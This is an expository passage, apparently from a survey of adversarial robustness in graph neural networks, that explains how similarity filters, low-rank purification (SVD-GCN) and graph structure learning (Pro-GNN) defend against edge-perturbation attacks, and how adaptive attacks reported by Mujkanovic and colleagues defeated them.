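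The original tests used attacks that did not account for the filter. Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation graphs with four methods, including Nettack. An undefended GCN classified at most 5% of these nodes correctly. With the filter, accuracy was 60% to 77.5% on Cora ML and 77.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer. Filtering a clean graph barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer (after they left out runs with unusually low accuracy).

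Wu and colleagues took the results as some evidence that the defence works regardless of the attack. All four attacks favoured similar kinds of edges, but they were all designed to fool a plain GCN, so nothing steered them away from edges the filter would catch.

### GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, started from the same pattern but put the similarity test inside the network. Jaccard-GCN cleans the graph once, while GNNGuard recalculates the weight of every edge in each layer:

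1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the current representations of the edge's two ends, $c_{uv} = h_u \cdot h_v / (\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|)$. In the first layer, these are the original features. In the second, they are the outputs of the first layer.
2. Drop edges between nodes that are too dissimilar. Zhang and Zitnik describe a learned rule for this, but according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, their released code turns that rule off and drops edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1.
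3. Divide each remaining similarity by the total for the node, so that its neighbours share a fixed amount of weight in proportion to their similarity.
4. Mix the new weights with those from the previous layer, in a proportion that the model learns. This "memory" keeps the graph from changing too abruptly between layers.

The paper that got past the Jaccard filter also gets past GNNGuard's filter in the first layer. It shares one keyword with the target, and each has four, so their cosine similarity is $1/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$.

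The reweighting in the third step should limit the damage from a false edge that clears the cut-off, but it does so much less in the released code than in Zhang and Zitnik's formula. If the target's three genuine neighbours each have a similarity of 0.5, the formula gives each of them 23% of the total weight, the target itself 20%, and the inserted paper 11%, or half as much as a genuine neighbour. The released code also replaces each neighbour's share $x$ of the total similarity with $e^x$. This flattens the differences, so the inserted paper gets 87% of a genuine neighbour's weight before the GCN's usual normalisation.

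GNNGuard did well in its original tests. Zhang and Zitnik attacked 40 Cora papers with Nettack, allowing as many edge changes as each paper had neighbours. A plain GCN classified 25.0% of them correctly. The Jaccard filter raised this to 52.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%. When Metattack changed 25% of all edges, GNNGuard raised accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%. With 5% of the edges changed, it made almost no difference (77.6%, against 77.1% without it).

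In one case, Nettack added four false citations between a paper on peer-to-peer networks and some very dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence. The retrained model misclassified the paper as AI instead of Internet technology. With GNNGuard, the model classified it correctly again, with a confidence of 0.489, close to the 0.536 on the clean graph.

They also tested GNNGuard with parts removed to see which mattered. Under a Nettack attack on the arXiv graph, accuracy was 42.5% with the full defence, 40.5% without the memory, 35.0% without pruning, and 23.5% with no defence. All these attacks were non-adaptive, so the numbers show how much each part helps when the attacker adds the kind of edge GNNGuard was designed to remove.

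Unlike with the Jaccard filter, an attacker could also make GNNGuard drop genuine edges, because the second layer compares representations that shift when the attacker adds neighbours. The memory would soften the effect, because an edge that fails in the second layer keeps part of its earlier weight. No experiment has measured how much of the damage from successful attacks comes from losing genuine edges this way.

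The risk is greater in a variant for graphs where linked nodes have different features. Zhang and Zitnik replaced the features with counts of small patterns around each node, such as triangles and stars. On a synthetic graph of 1,000 nodes, this raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. But an attacker can change those counts by adding or deleting edges, so even the first layer's similarity scores are no longer fixed.

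### Choosing edges that the filter keeps

Jaccard-GCN is easy to attack (the half-hour job mentioned earlier) because the keywords don't change, so an attacker can calculate in advance which pairs of papers the filter would leave connected. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited Nettack and their greedy brute force attack to those pairs. Gradient attacks on the whole model already ignore the other pairs in principle, since the gradient for those pairs is zero.

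GNNGuard needed two repairs to its gradients. The first concerned the hard cut-off. Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote the filtered similarity as

$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\, c_{ij}\, \mathbb{1}[c_{ij} \ge 0.1],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In this form, the direct slope with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $c_{ij}$ for any pair that passes the cut-off, whether or not the edge exists yet. The attacker can therefore compare edges that could be added. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that the released code puts the cut-off in a different place, and that the attacker has to move it to stop it from suppressing these gradients.

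The second repair changed the division in GNNGuard's third step. The code divides by the sum of a node's similarities, unless that sum is below a small constant, normally $10^{-6}$. It then divides by 1 to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. During a PGD attack, edges can have tiny fractional weights, so a node with no other surviving edges may have a sum just above the constant. Dividing by that sum can multiply a slope by almost a million. The repair raised the constant to $10^{-2}$, which limits the factor to 100.

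The resulting attacks differed between the two defences. Against Jaccard-GCN, the pairs of nodes they changed belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN. The attackers had to choose papers with some keywords in common, but they still found plenty in other classes. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that the Jaccard index is a poor way to identify edges between classes.

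GNNGuard restricted the attackers more. The attackers connected nodes with very similar features, and more of the changed pairs belonged to the same class, which suggests that the cut-off blocked some harmful edges. Part of the increase may come from deletions, since attackers usually delete edges within a class. Most changes were still additions, but deletions contributed disproportionately to the success of attacks on GNNGuard.

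A filter can't restore a deleted edge, so deletions always survive it. The plain average from earlier also shows why an attacker might come to prefer them. Suppose any paper similar enough to pass the filter scores −0.5 instead of −1. Each insertion then lowers the total by 0.5, while deleting a genuine neighbour lowers it by 1. The attacker needs nine insertions to flip the prediction, but only six changes if three are deletions and three are insertions.

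Both defences lost much of their reported robustness in these tests. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences, and only two kept some advantage over an undefended GCN. Neither Jaccard-GCN nor GNNGuard was one of them. Poor settings are unlikely to be the reason, because they tuned the defences to resist adaptive attacks while keeping clean accuracy constant, although for GNNGuard they found nothing much better than the original settings.

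They also repeated the test on a larger graph of arXiv papers, using PRBCD as the attack. This graph has continuous features instead of keyword lists, so the Jaccard filter was adapted to use cosine similarity. The filter gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack, but against an adaptive one it did slightly worse than a GCN with no filter. This was a single run, but it fits the results on the small graphs. The filter may do worse because it deletes useful edges while barely hindering an informed attacker.

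### Filters based on language-model embeddings

Similarity filters are still in use. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for graph models that work without task-specific training, includes GNNGuard among its defences. Some researchers have replaced keyword lists with representations from language models. A better measure of meaning could help a filter tell genuine edges from false ones, because papers on the same subject may use different words and unrelated papers may share a common word.

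*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, for example, deletes edges between nodes whose embeddings have low similarity, then trains a GCN on the purified graph with the same embeddings as node features. One source of embeddings was TAPE, which uses GPT-3.5 to explain each node's text and then fine-tunes a smaller language model on the texts and explanations.

The researchers poisoned four graphs. Metattack changed 20% of the edges. DICE, a simple method that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, had a budget of 40%. With TAPE embeddings, the GCN's accuracy was as follows:

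| Graph | Clean | Metattack, no filter | Metattack, filtered | DICE, no filter | DICE, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| Pubmed | 93.1% | 84.9% | 94.2% | 85.7% | 94.2% |
| Ogbn-products (Amazon products) | 85.9% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Tape-arxiv23 (recent arXiv papers) | 74.5% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 67.1% | 74.7% |

The filter worked very well on Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23 but barely helped on Cora, where it recovered less than one of the eleven percentage points lost to DICE. The researchers say its effectiveness depends on the threshold, and graphs with higher homophily usually need a lower one. They don't report the thresholds they used or how they chose them, so it is hard to know how well the filter would work on a new graph.

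On three graphs, accuracy after an attack and filtering was higher than on the clean, unfiltered graph, so undoing the attack can't explain the whole gain. The filter was probably also deleting genuine edges between classes, which can lower a GCN's accuracy even without an attack. DICE also deletes useful edges, which a filter can't restore, yet accuracy on Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23 still recovered fully. This suggests that much of the accuracy came from the embeddings themselves.

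The comparison with older defences is less informative. One of them, SimpGCN, lowered accuracy on Cora under Metattack from 74.6% with no defence to 42.9%, possibly because its settings were unsuitable.

None of the attackers knew about the filter. They had the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but knew nothing about the victim model, and the attack methods all predate this defence. Like the original evidence for Jaccard-GCN, these results therefore show only how the defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

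An informed attacker would look for pairs of nodes with similar embeddings but different classes. Better embeddings make these pairs harder to find. On Pubmed, about 24% of a paper's nearest neighbours had a different label when the researchers measured distance with word-frequency features, but only 8% did with TAPE embeddings. This could make the filter more robust than its predecessors, because the attacker has fewer harmful edges to choose from. Only an adaptive attack could show whether the reduction is enough.

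Such an attacker might also edit the texts. The researchers combined Metattack with automatic paraphrasing on Pubmed, using embeddings from another language model, E5-Large. The paraphrasing reduced accuracy further, from 84.7% to 77.1%. They didn't test this combination against the filter or design the paraphrases to evade it. An attacker who knew the filter could try to reword a paper so that its embedding moved closer to those of papers in another class, and then add edges that the filter would otherwise have deleted.

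## Replacing the graph with a low-rank approximation: SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN works on the whole graph at once, whereas Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard assess each edge by the two nodes it joins. It keeps the broad patterns of connection and discards the fine detail, on the theory that an attacker's few edges are part of that detail. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a defence against Nettack, and it worked fairly well. An adaptive attack later cut its accuracy on Cora ML to 9%, which is worse than guessing.

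### Splitting a graph into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

For an adjacency matrix, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are lists with one number per node. The entry of $p_i q_i^\top$ for a pair of nodes is the first node's number in $p_i$ times the second node's number in $q_i$. Each component of $A$ is one of these matrices multiplied by its singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures the component's strength. The sum of the $r$ strongest components is the rank-$r$ approximation $A_r$. By a classical theorem, no other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ in total squared error.

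In an undirected graph, $A$ is symmetric, so $p_i$ and $q_i$ can be chosen to be the same list up to a sign. That list is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i = \pm\sigma_i$.

Suppose a small graph consists of a star, in which one central paper is linked to nine others (its leaves), and a separate edge between two further papers, $u$ and $v$. The star has two components of strength 3 (with eigenvalues 3 and −3), the separate edge has two of strength 1, and all the rest have strength zero. A rank-2 approximation therefore reproduces the star exactly but erases the edge between $u$ and $v$, even though that edge is genuine, because its components are weaker than the star's.

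On a real graph, $A_r$ is a dense matrix in which nearly every pair of nodes has some weight, often tiny and sometimes negative. Storing it takes a lot of memory, and Lee and Park ran out when they tried SVD-GCN on the large arXiv graph.

### Why Nettack's changes looked like noise

Entezari and colleagues took the idea from image classification. Attacks on images tend to add noise to the fine, high-frequency detail, where people don't notice it, and JPEG compression destroys much of that noise. They compared the singular values of citation graphs before and after Nettack and saw a similar pattern, in which the weak components changed but the strongest hardly did. They called Nettack a "high-rank" attack because the components it changes come late in the ranking.

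They also gave an argument about size. In their tests, Nettack flips $d+2$ edges for a target with $d$ neighbours, and every flip touches the target. The changes therefore form a star around it, and a star with $n$ edges has strength $\sqrt{n}$. For a paper with seven neighbours, that means nine flips and a strength of 3. If the $r$-th component of the graph is stronger than this,

$$\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2},$$

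then the attack should end up among the discarded components. From a curve fitted to the node degrees, they estimated that at rank 10 fewer than 0.4% of nodes in any of their three graphs had enough neighbours to break the condition.

SVD-GCN trains an ordinary GCN on low-rank approximations of both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix. Entezari and colleagues tried ranks 5, 10, 15 and 50, and got the best results with 10. They attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data, changing both edges and features. On Citeseer, SVD-GCN classified 64% of the attacked nodes correctly, compared with 2% for an ordinary GCN.

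This was still 16 percentage points below SVD-GCN's accuracy on the clean graph. If the attack had disappeared as completely as estimated, the gap should have been close to zero. Changes to the features may explain part of the gap, since the size argument covers only edges.

### The authors' own adaptive test

Unusually for the time, Entezari and colleagues asked what would happen if an attacker aimed at the components that the defence keeps. Their attack, LowBlow, starts from Nettack's changes:

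1. Run Nettack and record the matrix of changes, $\delta A = A' - A$.
2. Decompose both $\delta A$ and the clean matrix $A$.
3. Replace some of the strongest components of $\delta A$ with the corresponding components of $A$.
4. Rebuild $\delta A$ from the altered list and add it to $A$.

They treated the features in the same way. The figures below are the share of target nodes classified correctly, with SVD-GCN at rank 10. PoliticalBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes.

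| Graph | GCN, clean | SVD-GCN, clean | GCN, Nettack | SVD-GCN, Nettack | GCN, LowBlow | SVD-GCN, LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 83% | 80% | 2% | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| Cora ML | 82% | 76% | 1% | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| PoliticalBlogs | 90% | 84% | 6–9% | 62% | 6% | 38% |

SVD-GCN was roughly half as accurate under LowBlow as under Nettack. Entezari and colleagues still concluded that the defence was sound, because LowBlow was noticeable. In a statistical test, the attacked graph's distribution of node degrees differed from the original's, mostly among nodes of very high degree. When the researchers allowed only edge changes that preserved the distribution, the changes again fell in the weak components. They inferred that any unnoticeable attack must be high-rank and that SVD-GCN would therefore stop it. They based this inference on a plot of singular values rather than a new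 measurement of accuracy.

However, LowBlow doesn't test the defence under the usual rules. The attacked graph should contain only whole edges, but rebuilding the matrix from altered components gives almost every entry a fractional weight, such as a link of strength 0.02 between two unrelated papers. The budget is also meant to limit the number of altered entries, and on Cora ML LowBlow could alter millions of them. We therefore can't infer from its success, or from its failure to stay hidden, what an attacker could do with a hundred real edges.

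The degree condition has a cost of its own. It restricts changes around high-degree nodes, which turned out to be where SVD-GCN is weakest.

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) also builds a low-rank attack, but does so by adding new nodes to the graph and leaving the existing edges unchanged. The attacker looks once at the model's outputs $Z$ and connects the new nodes to the old ones in proportion to the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$. Here too, the basic attack uses fractional weights and limits their total squared size, so its budget isn't comparable to a number of edge flips.

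### Why ordinary attacks fail

An attack computed on a plain GCN mostly adds edges that SVD-GCN then removes. In the small example, suppose the attacker connects $u$ to a third paper $w$, which had no edges before. The papers $v$, $u$ and $w$ form a chain with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. This is less than 3, so the rank-2 approximation leaves the chain out completely, and the new edge has no effect.

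The natural remedy is to put the decomposition inside the attack and compute gradients through it. For this the attacker needs to know how the eigenvectors respond to a small change $dA$. The standard formula is

$$dq_k = \sum_{m \ne k} \frac{q_m^\top\, dA\, q_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_m}\, q_m.$$

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the derivative becomes very large. Large graphs have many eigenvalues close together. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) reports a median gap of about 0.0004 between singular values in a real graph matrix. Dividing by that gap multiplies a term in the derivative by about 2,500.

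Gradient formulas for the SVD are even more fragile, because they divide by differences between squared singular values. In the star, both kept components have a singular value of exactly 3, so the calculation divides by zero. The rank-2 approximation itself is stable there, and the failure comes only from how the software computes the gradient.

Many testers have avoided the problem. Lee and Park, for example, tested SVD-GCN only on graphs that PRBCD had perturbed to attack an undefended GCN. Such graphs tend to contain the kind of edges SVD-GCN was designed to remove.

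### A substitute for the decomposition

Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition during the search with

$$Q(A') = A_r + dA \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pi_{ii} + \Pi_{jj}\right).$$

Here $dA = A' - A$ holds the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrix $\Pi = \sum_{k \le r} q_k q_k^\top$ is the projection onto the kept eigenvectors of the clean graph. Other texts call this projection $P$, but here $P$ is the purifier. The attacker computes $A_r$ and $W$ once. After that, the gradient for each edge is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a fixed number $W_{ij}$, so it cannot explode.

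The formula follows from one main assumption and one shortcut. On the clean graph, keeping the $r$ strongest components is the same as multiplying by the projection, on either side:

$$A_r = \Pi A = A \Pi.$$

Now assume that the attacker's changes barely move the kept eigenvectors, so that $\Pi$ still applies to the attacked graph. The two products $\Pi A'$ and $A'\Pi$ are no longer equal, but their average is symmetric, as an undirected graph requires:

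$$A'_r \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pi A' + A' \Pi\right) = A_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pi\, dA + dA\, \Pi\right).$$

Written out, the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ in the last bracket is

$$\sum_k \Pi_{ik}\, dA_{kj} + \sum_k dA_{ik}\, \Pi_{kj}.$$

Most of these terms describe how a change to one edge affects the weights of other pairs. The shortcut is to ignore them and keep only the terms containing $dA_{ij}$ itself, which are $\Pi_{ii}\, dA_{ij}$ and $dA_{ij}\, \Pi_{jj}$. Half their sum is $dA_{ij} W_{ij}$.

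$\Pi_{ii}$ is the sum of the squares of node $i$'s entries in the kept eigenvectors. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how fully those eigenvectors describe the node. $W_{ij}$ is then a rough estimate of how much of a flipped edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ will remain after purification.

### Why the attack goes through hubs

In the star example, the two kept eigenvectors each have an entry of size $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the centre and $1/(3\sqrt{2})$ for every leaf. Squaring and adding gives

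$$\Pi_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1, \qquad \Pi_{\text{leaf}} = \tfrac1{18} + \tfrac1{18} = \tfrac19, \qquad \Pi_u = \Pi_v = 0.$$

A new edge from $u$ to the centre scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. A new edge from $u$ to a leaf scores $(0 + 1/9)/2$, or about 0.06, and one between two leaves scores 0.11. Mujkanovic and colleagues discarded candidates that scored below 0.2. In this graph, that cut-off leaves only flips that involve the centre.

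The same thing has to happen on a real graph, because the values $\Pi_{ii}$ always add up to $r$. At rank 10, the values for the 2,485 papers in Cora ML would add up to 10, an average of 0.004 each. A flip that scores 0.2 needs at least one end with a value of 0.2 or more, and at most 50 papers can have a value that high. These tend to be papers with many connections, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their successful attacks linked nodes to high-degree nodes.

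*Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) reports that, with the low-rank defence, choosing the labelled training nodes by their position in the graph usually gave worse protection than choosing them at random. The researchers suggest this may be because high-degree nodes often dominate low-rank approximations, so the selection added little new information.

How good is the substitute? The example is small enough to check by recomputing the rank-2 approximation after each change:

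| New edge | Score in the substitute | Actual weight after purification |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ to the centre | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| $u$ to a leaf | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| $u$ to an unconnected paper | 0 | 0 |

The substitute gets the sizes wrong by more than a factor of two, because the eigenvectors do move when $u$ joins the star. But it puts the three edges in the right order, which is what an attacker needs to choose between them.

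The first row also shows a flaw in the size argument from 2020. A single new edge has a strength of 1, well below the kept components' strength of 3, so by that argument the purifier should remove it. Instead, the purifier keeps it at slightly more than its full weight. Comparing strengths works only when the attacker's changes have nothing in common with the kept patterns, but an edge to the centre adds to the largest pattern in the graph.

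The purifier makes this attack worse. After the attacker adds a single edge linking $u$ to the centre, the approximation gives that false edge a weight of 1.10 but gives $u$'s genuine edge to $v$ only 0.12. After the GCN's usual normalisation, the centre counts about four times as much as $v$ in the first layer's calculation for $u$. Without the purifier, $v$ would count more than twice as much as the centre.

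### The result on Cora ML

After about three days' work, Mujkanovic and colleagues cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% with a global poisoning attack limited to 2.5% of the edges, or about 127 flips. A global evasion attack limited to 5% of the edges cut it to 9%.

Cora ML has seven classes, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. If a model scores only 9%, the attack is steering it to wrong answers. Even with twice that budget, Geisler and colleagues' PGD attack had left an undefended GCN at 66.2% accuracy. The gap is hard to explain by differences in set-up.

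The testers measured both figures on the real decomposition, not on the substitute. SVD-GCN can still appear fairly robust against ready-made attacks, and it would partly pass even a test on the same project's collection of attacked graphs (described in the section on the 2022 re-test).

### Spectral purification of graph foundation models

Kumar and Mishra tried the same purifier on a graph foundation model, a newer kind of model that is trained once and then applied to graphs from many different fields. Such a model first converts every graph into a common representation. OpenGraph, for example, builds this representation from the SVD of the adjacency matrix, then classifies the nodes with a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

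They placed SVD-GCN's purification step in front of OpenGraph, keeping 50 components, and let an attacker change 20% of the edges after training. They report attack success as the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. The accuracies under attack in this table are calculated from that share and each model's own clean accuracy.

| Graph | Purifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
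|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | No | 60.7% | 0.146 | 52% |
| Citeseer | Yes | 41.7% | 0.063 | 39% |
| PubMed | No | 66.7% | 0.170 | 55% |
| PubMed | Yes | 39.9% | 0.364 | 25% |

On Citeseer, the purifier cut attack success by more than half, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 19 points, and the purified model was less accurate under attack than the unprotected one. On PubMed, the purifier made all three measures worse.

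Kumar and Mishra's explanation is that OpenGraph already reduces the graph to its strongest components. A second such reduction keeps the components that the attack changes, so it mostly removes useful information.

In their attack on OpenGraph, Kumar and Mishra also estimated how each edge would rotate the eigenvectors, instead of freezing them as Mujkanovic and colleagues did in the 2022 substitute. They used the derivative formula above but limited the denominators that were close to zero. An ordinary gradient attack, which left the rotation out, had slightly improved OpenGraph's accuracy. With the rotation included, attack success reached 0.15 when the attacker changed 10% of the edges, against 0.03 for random changes. At 20% the advantage was smaller, 0.16 against 0.09.

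Freezing the eigenvectors was enough to break SVD-GCN but not OpenGraph. One likely reason is that SVD-GCN's classifier takes the rebuilt graph as input, where a new edge to a hub appears directly, while OpenGraph's transformer takes the eigenvectors as input.

The purifier may do even worse than the table suggests. Kumar and Mishra give no result for an attacker who accounts for it, although they ran such tests on their other defences. They also had stronger attacks available. When they gave the unpurified OpenGraph PubMed graphs that PGD had produced against a plain GCN, with 20% of the edges changed, attack success was 0.63. Their own attack, which was designed for OpenGraph, reached 0.30 in the same comparison.

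## Learning a cleaner graph during training: Pro-GNN

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph once, then train a classifier on the result, whereas Pro-GNN (short for Property GNN) does both together. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) treats the adjacency matrix as learnable, like the classifier's weights.

Pro-GNN is a defence against poisoning, based on observations of how Metattack changes a graph. The attack raised the rank and singular values of the adjacency matrix, and it tended to join nodes with very different features. Removing the false edges also lowered the rank faster than removing genuine ones. Pro-GNN therefore learns a graph that stays close to the observed one but is sparse, has low rank and joins similar nodes.

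### One update of the graph

Let $A'$ be the observed graph, which may be poisoned, and $S$ the learned one, whose entries are weights between 0 and 1. Pro-GNN minimises

$$\|A' - S\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S, X), y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \beta\|S\|_* + \alpha\|S\|_1$$

over both $S$ and the classifier's parameters $\theta$. The first term is the total squared difference between the two graphs, and the second is the classifier's training loss. The third is large when $S$ joins nodes with different features ($x_i$ holds node $i$'s features and $d_i$ is its total edge weight in $S$). The last two are the sum of the singular values of $S$, known as the nuclear norm, and the sum of the sizes of its entries. The Greek letters in front set how much each term counts.

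Training starts with $S = A'$ and random classifier weights. Each update of $S$ then goes as follows:

1. Take a gradient step on the first three terms. This adjusts the edge weights to fit the training labels better, pulls $S$ back towards the observed graph, and lowers the weights between dissimilar nodes.
2. Decompose $S$ and subtract a fixed amount from every singular value, stopping at zero.
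3. Subtract a small fixed amount from every entry, again stopping at zero.
4. Make $S$ symmetric and clip its entries to the range 0 to 1.

The classifier trains on the new $S$ for a few steps, and the cycle repeats.

The small graph from the previous section shows what the second and third steps do. A central paper has edges to nine leaves, $u$ has a genuine edge to $v$, and the attacker has added a false edge from $u$ to the centre. Suppose that the update subtracts 0.5 from every singular value and then 0.1 from every entry. (Real updates are much smaller, but there are many of them.)

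| Pair | Observed weight | After shrinking singular values | After shrinking entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and a leaf | 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| $u$ and the centre (false edge) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| $u$ and $v$ (genuine edge) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| $v$ and a leaf (no edge) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Shrinking the singular values creates faint links between papers that had none, such as $v$ and the leaves, and shrinking the entries then removes them. The false edge to the centre ends up stronger than the genuine edge, as it did with SVD-GCN. The effect is milder because Pro-GNN gradually weakens the minor patterns instead of discarding them, so the genuine edge keeps 0.51 of its weight rather than 0.12. The gradient step can also correct the mistake if $u$ and the centre have different keywords.

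### The original tests

Jin and colleagues poisoned graphs first and trained the defences on them afterwards. Accuracy on Cora under Metattack was as follows:

| Share of edges changed | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 52.1% | 69.7% |

At 25%, a classifier that ignored the graph scored 62.1%. Pro-GNN was the only one of the four that still benefited from the edges.

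Learning the graph and the classifier together mattered most when the attack was small. With 5% of the edges changed, a variant that learned $S$ first and trained the classifier afterwards scored 73.7%, worse than no defence. At 25% it scored 70.6%, slightly better than Pro-GNN. When Jin and colleagues tried the terms one at a time, the low-rank term helped most.

The attacks in these tests were Metattack, Nettack and random edges, and none of them took Pro-GNN into account.

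### Why the defence is hard to attack

A poisoning attacker who knows about Jaccard-GCN can work out in advance which edges the filter will delete. Pro-GNN has no fixed rule of that kind, because the purifier takes shape during training. Leaving out the details of each step, training follows

$$S_{k+1} = \text{update}(S_k, \theta_k, A'), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \text{train}(\theta_k, S_{k+1}), \qquad S_0 = A'.$$

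Training starts from the poisoned graph $A'$, which also enters every later update through the term that keeps $S$ close to it. Each $S$ affects the next classifier, which affects the next $S$. To compute a meta-gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of each edge through this whole chain of updates. Every update includes a singular value decomposition, which has the gradient problems described in the previous section. On Cora ML, $S$ also has about 6.2 million entries, and the attacker needs a record of every update.

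The easier route is to build an evasion attack with PGD and then train a new Pro-GNN on the resulting graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried this and found that the damage largely disappeared unless the new model used the same random seed as the attacked one. The seed is the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. An undefended GCN showed the same effect, but less strongly. One plausible reason is that a different seed leads Pro-GNN to learn a different $S$ as well as a different classifier, so edge changes that worked against the first pair no longer work against the second.

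A real attacker is unlikely to know the victim's seed. A tester who stopped here could easily have reported that Pro-GNN resists adaptive poisoning.

### The combined attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues overcame these problems one by one.

They first removed much of the dependence on the seed by switching between several auxiliary models during the PGD attack, as described earlier.

Training several copies of Pro-GNN is slow, mainly because of the low-rank term. The attack therefore omitted that term from the auxiliary models, which did not weaken it. It also omitted the term when computing meta-gradients, because the term is not differentiable. The attacker's version of Pro-GNN still fitted the labels, stayed near the observed graph and favoured similar neighbours, but it no longer shrank the singular values.

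PGD also needed random restarts, and Meta-PGD quickly stalled until they started it from a strong poisoned graph already found for an undefended GCN. They report that the attack needed all of these remedies together.

For the final measurement, they put the low-rank term back and trained the complete defence on the poisoned graph. Restoring the term matters more here than it would for most defences, because that term had helped most in the original tests. If the term had been able to undo the new attack, accuracy would have recovered at this stage.

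The low-rank term may have been less useful than it first seemed because it targets a pattern produced by particular attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared singular values before and after their own attacks and found that effective attacks on a plain GCN can change the strong components. Shrinking the weak components does little against such attacks.

### How much protection was left

Pro-GNN gave no meaningful advantage over an undefended GCN in these tests. Hou, Feng and colleagues later ran adaptive PGD evasion attacks on both models and published exact figures for Cora ML in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023).

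| Attack | Budget | GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Global | 5% | 75.3% | 76.5% |
| Global | 20% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Global | 40% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| Local | 20% | 40.7% | 47.3% |
| Local | 50% | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Local | 100% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

Pro-GNN kept a lead of one to three points under global attack. A classifier that ignored the graph scored 65.0% in those tests, so by a budget of 20% both models would have done better without any edges. Pro-GNN's leads under local attack look larger at small budgets, but those results varied by six to ten points between data splits.

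Even the small global lead may not be real. Many researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, while few have tried to attack Pro-GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that measured accuracy is therefore probably closer to the worst case for a GCN than for any of the defences. A slightly better attack on Pro-GNN could close a gap of one or two points.

Evasion is also an awkward test for a defence that cleans the graph during training. Accuracy fell, so the trained classifier must have received the altered graph in some form, not only the $S$ learned from the clean graph. These figures may therefore depend more on the classifier than on the purifier.

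The graphs built to attack Pro-GNN were among the most damaging when Mujkanovic and colleagues tested them on other defences, especially in poisoning. Perhaps changes that still work across several seeds and a relearned graph exploit weaknesses that many models share, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Difficulty is a poor guide to robustness

Mujkanovic and colleagues broke SVD-GCN with one theoretical idea, but they describe their attack on Pro-GNN as engineering and tinkering. Their experiments on Pro-GNN and GRAND also take several days to reproduce on a GPU, while most of the others take a few hours.

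None of this effort led to higher accuracy under attack. The early attempts failed because the attack fitted one seed, the search got stuck, or a gradient was missing. Each of these problems with finding a damaging graph had a fix. A failed first attack is weak evidence that a defence like this works, particularly when the attackers also designed the defence.

A single attacker with little time may give up on breaking a defence after a few days, but the work only has to be done once. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their code and attacked graphs, and they found that reusing earlier adjustments can quickly break even difficult defences. They argue that whoever proposes a defence should carry the burden of proof and make a reasonable effort to break it first.

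An attacker may also be able to avoid computing the long chain of gradients. *Adaptive Multi-Space Defense Framework Against Adversarial Attacks* points out that attackers can apply the same constraints that these defences rely on. Against Pro-GNN, an attacker could add penalties for high rank and dissimilar neighbours to the attack's own objective. The changes would then already look clean by Pro-GNN's standards, but the extra constraints might make them less harmful.

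### Later defences that learn or refine the graph

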